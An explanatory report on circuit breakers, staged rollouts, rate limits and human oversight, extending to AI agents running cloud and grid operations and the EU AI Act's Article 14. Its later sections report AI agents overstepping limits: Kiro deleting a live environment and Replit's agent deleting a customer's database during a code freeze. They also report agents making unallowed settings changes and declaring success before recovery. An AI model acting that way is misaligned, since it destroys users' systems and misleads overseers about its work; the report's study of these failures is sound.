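People may also act differently when they expect a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who do not want to be stuck with shares they cannot sell. In the model, some sell early as the market nears the threshold, which makes the price fall faster and a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen and colleagues then examined E-Mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further falls became more likely. This pattern fits the model, but bad news can also produce it, since news that pushes a market down by 6% tends to make it volatile too. The model isolates the effect of the halt by comparing markets with and without one, but the accuracy of that comparison depends on the model's assumptions about investors.

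Researchers disagree about how the four US market-wide halts of March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, affected trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a halt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study on the website of the exchanges' trade body, found instead that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and trading costs immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the trigger and would probably have been fine without the halts. Four halts within ten days of the same crisis are too few to settle the disagreement.

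There is stronger evidence against setting the threshold too tight. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide trading halt at 5%. It triggered on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

Chen recommends setting the threshold according to how much a market normally moves. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the market would close at least 5% down about once every 44 trading days. With a standard deviation of 1%, it would do so about once in 14,000 years. Real markets have heavier tails than this, but the more volatile market would still reach a 5% threshold far more often.

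Automatic trading halts have been unusually frequent in South Korea. The country's "sidecar" suspends computer-driven orders in one direction for five minutes after index futures have moved at least 5% for a minute. By 30 July 2026, it had been triggered 43 times that year on the main KOSPI index, compared with 26 in 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). On both 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a full halt. Critics think orders build up during the five minutes and then arrive all at once. The economist Shin Se-don considers the falls an inevitable correction after the market overheated.

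Full halts have become common too. The KOSPI had its ninth of 2026 on 15 October, according to The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026). It had only six before 2026, judging by the count in India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026).

If Shin is right, these halts could not have prevented the falls. A pause can help when buyers have briefly disappeared, as in 2010, but it does little when investors have decided that shares are worth less. Both situations can trigger the same price threshold, so Chen wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that basing halts on volatility instead of price reduces the harmful effects before a halt.

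### Staged rollout

Traders can resume trading after a halt, but a bad software update may leave a machine unable to receive the next update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Windows software at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Cybersecurity Dive cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

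The Hacker News (2024) describes the main fault as a mismatch in the number of inputs the software handled. CrowdStrike had released the update based on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many machines crashed, restarted and crashed again, so withdrawing the update did not repair them. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

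In a staged rollout, a company updates a few machines and checks for problems before updating more. Suppose it sends an update to 0.1% of 8.5 million machines, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them. If it needs 78 minutes to notice a problem and waits two hours between stages, a faulty update crashes 8,500 machines. If it waits only 15 minutes between stages, the update reaches every machine after 45 minutes, and they all crash before the company notices the problem.

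Automatic checks can shorten the wait between stages of an update. Software can count how many updated machines are still reporting and hold back the next stage until the count is high enough. It must treat a missing report as a failure, because a crashed machine cannot send one. After the outage, CrowdStrike added more stages and acceptance checks to its rollout, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

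Security companies have good reason to hurry, because attackers can exploit a new weakness while customers wait. A short first stage with a reliable automatic check therefore suits them better than a long wait for complaints.

Installing new code in stages helps only if the stages test what has changed. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July 2012. But the programme that used the code did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not test how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

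### Rate limits

A rate limit gives operators time to respond by restricting how quickly software can make changes. Suppose a service needs 70% of its servers, and a faulty health check starts removing healthy ones. Without a limit, it could remove them all in seconds. If it can remove only 5% of all servers every ten minutes, starting at once, it takes an hour to remove more than the service can spare. The time operators have to respond is roughly the spare capacity divided by the permitted rate of change.

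The limit also slows correct changes. If 20% of the servers really have failed, the software takes half an hour to remove them all, and customers' requests keep reaching broken servers meanwhile. Engineers can shorten this delay by letting an operator confirm the failures and then approve faster removal.

A limit on the number of changes does not prevent a single very damaging one, such as the clean-up that emptied AWS's address record.

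### The cost of false stops

False stops, like false alarms, matter less when each one causes little disruption. On 14 September 2026, the Korea Exchange began evening trading in about 2,700 stocks. Its limits on individual stocks were triggered 1,637 times in four hours, about four times as often as during the day, although overall price swings were smaller. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes the frequent triggering largely to thin trading, in which even a small order can move a price sharply.

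Each halt lasted only two minutes, and together the halts took up about 0.5% of the possible trading time across 2,700 shares and four hours. Some were probably useful, because collecting orders for two minutes can produce a fairer price than one small order would. By contrast, a single unnecessary nationwide ground stop can strand passengers for days, and unnecessary load shedding can put hospital patients at risk.

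Designers can avoid some false stops by waiting for confirmation. A US share that reaches the edge of its price band halts only if it stays there for 15 seconds, and Moise and Flaherty found that most such episodes ended within that time. But the wait has to fit within the time budget, and 15 seconds would have been far too long for Knight's $2 million limit.

Another way to limit the harm from a false trigger is to make the first response small. US market-wide halts have further thresholds at 13% and 20%, and only the last ends trading for the day. Britain's load shedding also works in stages, so a false trigger at the first stage would cut off only a small share of demand. Staged responses work less well when a failure spreads very quickly, because the system may pass the later thresholds before the first response takes effect.

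### Who may stop, restart or override

A manual stop is still useful for failures that no automatic limit covers. Knight's staff could see the growing position when the market opened, but the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That guidance could have been to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. The staff on duty should be able to do this without finding a senior manager, because a few minutes of lost trading would have cost Knight far less than a few more minutes of wrong trades.

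Restarting deserves more caution. Whoever decides to restart should have evidence that the danger has passed, and preferably should not be losing money while the system is stopped. In US share trading, the exchange that lists a security declares the halt and reopens trading. A company with a large losing position cannot exempt itself, even if it is sure the halt is a mistake.

Traders also need to know what rules will apply afterwards. In 2010, some companies were less willing to trade because they did not know which trades exchanges would cancel. Regulators and exchanges later adopted more objective standards for cancelling trades, which left less to decide during the next emergency.

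Someone must still be able to override a limit that is doing harm, as AWS engineers did when they switched off the automatic removal of servers. But a disabled limit cannot respond to a real failure. An override that expires after half an hour unless renewed would reduce this risk. It would also give busy engineers another deadline to remember, so the system should warn them before the limit comes back on.

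## AI systems as operators, and the legal duty to oversee them

Engineers have little time for diagnosis during an outage, and companies have begun to give some of that work to AI. At the end of 2026, AI mostly forecasts and advises in grid control rooms. In cloud computing, it also diagnoses incidents and repairs some of them, sometimes before a person has looked at the problem.

### Advice on the grid, action in the cloud

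Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, points out that the energy industry has used AI for decades, though language models are new to it. His timeline of control room technology runs from the slide rule to generative AI.

Forecasting is the established use of machine learning in grid operations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, lists uses in planning and operations at several grid companies. It presents the technology as support for operators, whom its recommendations would help to decide faster at critical moments. This gain in speed is expected but not measured.

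North American rules help explain why AI only advises. NERC requires companies to fill real-time operating posts with people who hold its certificate, and software cannot hold one. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association says notes the growing complexity of the grid and the rush of new products. The paper is not binding, so the certified operator remains responsible for acting on a recommendation.

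AWS and Microsoft sell AI agents that investigate incidents. These agents are programs that use a language model to choose their own steps as they read logs and measurements, run commands and look at the results. The maker of another agent, Devin Oncall, advertises that the agent answers alerts first and passes them to a person when needed.

### Tests on live faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 faults in working cloud systems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. Each agent had to state the cause and then repair the system. With models from early 2026, the agents named the right cause in 38 to 73% of runs, repaired the fault in 40 to 79%, and did both in 27 to 61%.

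AI agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks had left out, such as hardware faults and metastable failures. One agent both diagnosed and repaired 64% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 18% of the new ones. In the metastable failures, agents reliably noticed a faulty setting in the application, such as one that made programs retry too often, but none also identified the resource shortage that interacted with it. Engineers have had a name for metastable failures since 2021, and a fault that nobody has described would presumably be harder still.

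Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, even when they had already found evidence of the real cause. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly when Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, which occur in any real control room.

Agents that misidentified the cause of a fault still fixed it in 22 to 62% of runs, either because a standard remedy happened to work or because they saw that the problem persisted and tried something else. Trial and error is reasonable on a web service that is already down, but in a power system each wrong attempt could disconnect part of the grid.

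In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave models from autumn 2026 a stricter test. They planted faults in three business applications, kept simulated customer traffic running, and gave each agent an hour and narrow permissions. After the agent finished, they measured the service under load for three minutes. They also checked whether the repair would last, for example by restarting the service, and whether the agent had stayed within its task. Across 3,000 runs of 20 tasks, the best combination of model and settings passed 64% of the time.

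The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but many runs later failed. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, 41% still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, often by changing a setting again after the repair. Letting eight of the models reason for longer raised their pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

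In the AWS outage of October 2025, it was also hard to tell when the system had fully recovered. An agent that closed the incident when DynamoDB came back would have missed most of the outage.

Fu and colleagues cite one comparison with people, a benchmark of database faults on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. A grid company would instead need to compare operators who have AI advice with operators who do not. The nuclear simulator study comes closest to this, but its computer guidance never failed, while the agents in these tests were often wrong.

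### What people had approved

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which interrupted service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended. It said the incident affected only one cost-reporting service in one region in China. Kiro requests approval by default before it acts.

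The two accounts are compatible. The agent made a poor choice, and the permissions were too broad to contain it. Amazon argues that any other tool could have caused the same outage. Any tool with the same permissions could have, but an engineer fixing a small problem by hand would probably have hesitated before deleting the whole environment.

Instructions alone do not reliably stop an AI agent from causing damage. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, although the customer had told it to change nothing and nobody had approved the deletion. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

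It is harder to establish how often AI-written code causes outages. Clark and colleagues write that major services already suffer such outages, citing a Business Insider report from March 2026. According to its headline, Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. Amazon said that none of them involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be true, because an AI tool can cause an outage without writing code, for example by giving bad advice that leads an engineer to enter a faulty command.

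Redick (2026), in *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, also describes minutes wasted on false positives during outages and an "over-eager AI auto-remediator" that adds to the confusion. This is one engineer's experience, but it matches the agents' tendency to pursue the first anomaly they find.

### When a faster diagnosis helps

The agents that Clark and colleagues tested took an average of 2 to 11 minutes to reach a diagnosis, while AWS engineers needed 50 minutes in October 2025. A correct diagnosis after five minutes could have saved hours, as in the example of the expired leases. The comparison favors the agents, because their test systems were far smaller than AWS. An agent might also have been unavailable that night if it depended on the failed database, as some of the engineers' tools did.

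Whether a fast but fallible diagnosis helps depends on the time available. In an example with assumed numbers, an engineer working alone always finds the cause in 50 minutes. An agent offers a diagnosis after 5 minutes that is right 70% of the time, and the engineer needs 10 minutes to check it. The engineer then knows the cause after 15 minutes if the diagnosis is right, but after 65 minutes if it is wrong, because they have to start again.

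With a time limit of 30 minutes, the engineer alone would always be too late, and the agent raises the chance of success from zero to 70%. With a limit of 60 minutes, the engineer alone would always succeed, and checking the agent's answer first causes a failure 30% of the time. The company can avoid this loss by having one engineer check the agent's diagnosis while another continues the ordinary search. The need for two engineers is a reason not to cut the night shift when the company introduces the agent.

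None of this helps with a failure that lasts seconds, because even the fastest agent took an average of 114 seconds to reach a diagnosis. The final voltage rise in Spain lasted about 80 seconds. Smaller neural networks can respond much faster, but one that acts within a fraction of a second serves as automatic protection and needs the same kind of testing.

### Shared models and ignored evidence

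Two control rooms can check each other's judgement only if they do not make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of emergencies. Two neighbouring control rooms with unrelated assistants would both receive dangerous advice in 0.25% of the emergencies they share. If both used the same model and manuals, the figure could approach 5%.

*SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), warns of this common-mode risk. It describes a grid company whose assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these documents, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. The scenario is an illustration, and the review does not measure how often shared models would fail together.

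The benchmarks provide a little evidence on whether different AI agents make the same mistakes. When Clark and colleagues simulated a failing disk, two different agents blamed the application's own software in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk. But Fu and colleagues found that different combinations of model and software failed in different ways. Some ran out of time, while others changed settings they should have left alone. A company that wants a second opinion from AI should therefore get it from a different model, preferably one that reads different documents.

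Several agents working together do not necessarily correct one another either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague for information. It renamed its account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply.

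These were office and research tasks, and an AI model did the classifying. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often teams of agents succeed. But Ohio's operators also gave too little weight to the warnings they received in 2003, so adding agents that behave the same way would not have helped much.

Operators may also lose practice as agents take over routine incidents, a concern Bainbridge raised long ago. The evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation, but it probably applies to agents too, because they do best on familiar faults.

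### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough, and that the degree of autonomy should depend on the task. They would let AI act alone within fixed constraints where people are physically too slow, such as in stopping a cascading electrical failure. In steady operation, a person would supervise the AI and could override it. When service is being restored, a person would have to approve each step. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits, because AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data.

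The argument is theoretical, but the benchmark results on unfamiliar failures support its last step. Requiring approval during restoration also makes sense, because the system is already down and a few minutes of delay usually do less harm than a second collapse.

The scheme is harder to apply when a failure is both fast and unexpected. Spain's blackout required action within seconds, which favors full automation, but it was also the first of its kind in Europe, which favors human command. Nobody could have classified it correctly while it was happening. A company therefore has to assume that some fast failures will be unfamiliar, and always limit what the AI can do on its own.

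Thapa and colleagues call a similar approach bounded deployment. The AI gets only the permissions its task requires, other software controls its access to tools, and people can undo its changes. The Kiro incident is a good argument for limiting permissions in this way. Permissions also have to specify which settings the agent can change and by how much. In 448 of the failed runs in Fu and colleagues' test, the agent made a settings change that its task did not allow, and in some of these it changed the right setting by too much.

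### What Article 14 asks of people

The EU's AI Act turns oversight into a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the first paragraph, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, goes on to list what the system must enable the overseer to do:

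- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The system must make these possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no response time.

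These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI that forms part of certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs an AI system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14 if it avoids significant design changes, which gives it an incentive to put off major updates even though such software improves every few months.

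### Which systems the duty covers

The EU AI Act classifies AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is a safety component in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include financial markets or air traffic control. Aviation has its own safety law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under that law.

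The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure may endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines on how to apply the category.

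| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warning a grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting imbalances between supply and demand on a grid | No |
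| Managing trouble tickets or predicting load on a network | No |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, and a company could describe the same product as either one. Both systems alert people who then decide what to do, and an operator who checks an anomaly is usually making a decision about load or stability.

The European Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false warning does not itself create an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, such as those in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's alarm software only informed operators but its failure to do so contributed to the outage. An AI replacement could qualify under the second part of the definition because its failure could endanger people, but the Commission's example suggests it would not.

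An agent that repairs cloud services would probably fall outside the category too, as a tool for improving operations. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the route into the category narrow. However, companies cannot avoid the category just by dividing a task among several agents. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines, which the Commission may still revise, cover linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose.

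### The duty in a failure that lasts seconds

Suppose that in 2028 a high-risk AI system controls voltage on part of a European grid. It misreads a disturbance and makes it worse, and generators begin to disconnect 20 seconds later. The operator in the earlier example, who needed 13 minutes to respond, would be too late to override it.

A company could argue that limits set in advance meet the duty. It might restrict how fast the AI can change the voltage, and hand control to a conventional automatic controller if the voltage leaves a set range. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and one oversight measure it accepts is a built-in constraint that the system cannot override. Where no person could act in time, such a constraint is arguably the appropriate and proportionate measure.

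The wording also supports the opposite view. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and a limit on the rate of change doesn't give anyone that ability. It also doesn't enable anyone to understand the system or notice when its output begins to look strange.

The more plausible reading is that the company needs both limits on the AI and a person who can intervene. The limits would cover the seconds in which nobody can act. The person would still have to be able to switch the AI off when the grid's margin looks thin, or reverse its actions afterwards. Courts cannot settle the question before the duty applies.

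On this reading, a company can comply with Article 14 and still have no one who could stop this failure. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers use accumulated evidence to redesign the system. For failures this fast, the useful human work is systemic oversight, which includes choosing the limits, testing them and revising them after near misses.

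The Act also assumes that the stop button can halt the system in a safe state. If the AI controls the only equipment absorbing reactive power, stopping it during a voltage rise could turn the disturbance into a blackout. A safe halt therefore requires switching to a working substitute, such as the conventional controller, which the company has to keep ready at all times.

Regulators could make the duty more concrete by borrowing the comparison the NRC uses for nuclear plants. A company that relied on a person to stop its AI would have to show that ordinary crews can reliably do so in the time available. If the crews could not, the company would have to show that the limits hold without them.

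Europe already accepts automatic protection that acts too quickly for people to intervene. The relays that cut off British customers in 2019 acted in under a second, and similar relays operate across the EU. They fall outside the AI Act because people wrote their rules in full. Engineers can test in advance what a relay will do at any frequency, but they cannot do this for a controller that has learned its behaviour from data. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. Engineers could then test at least the limits set by those functions as thoroughly as they test a relay.
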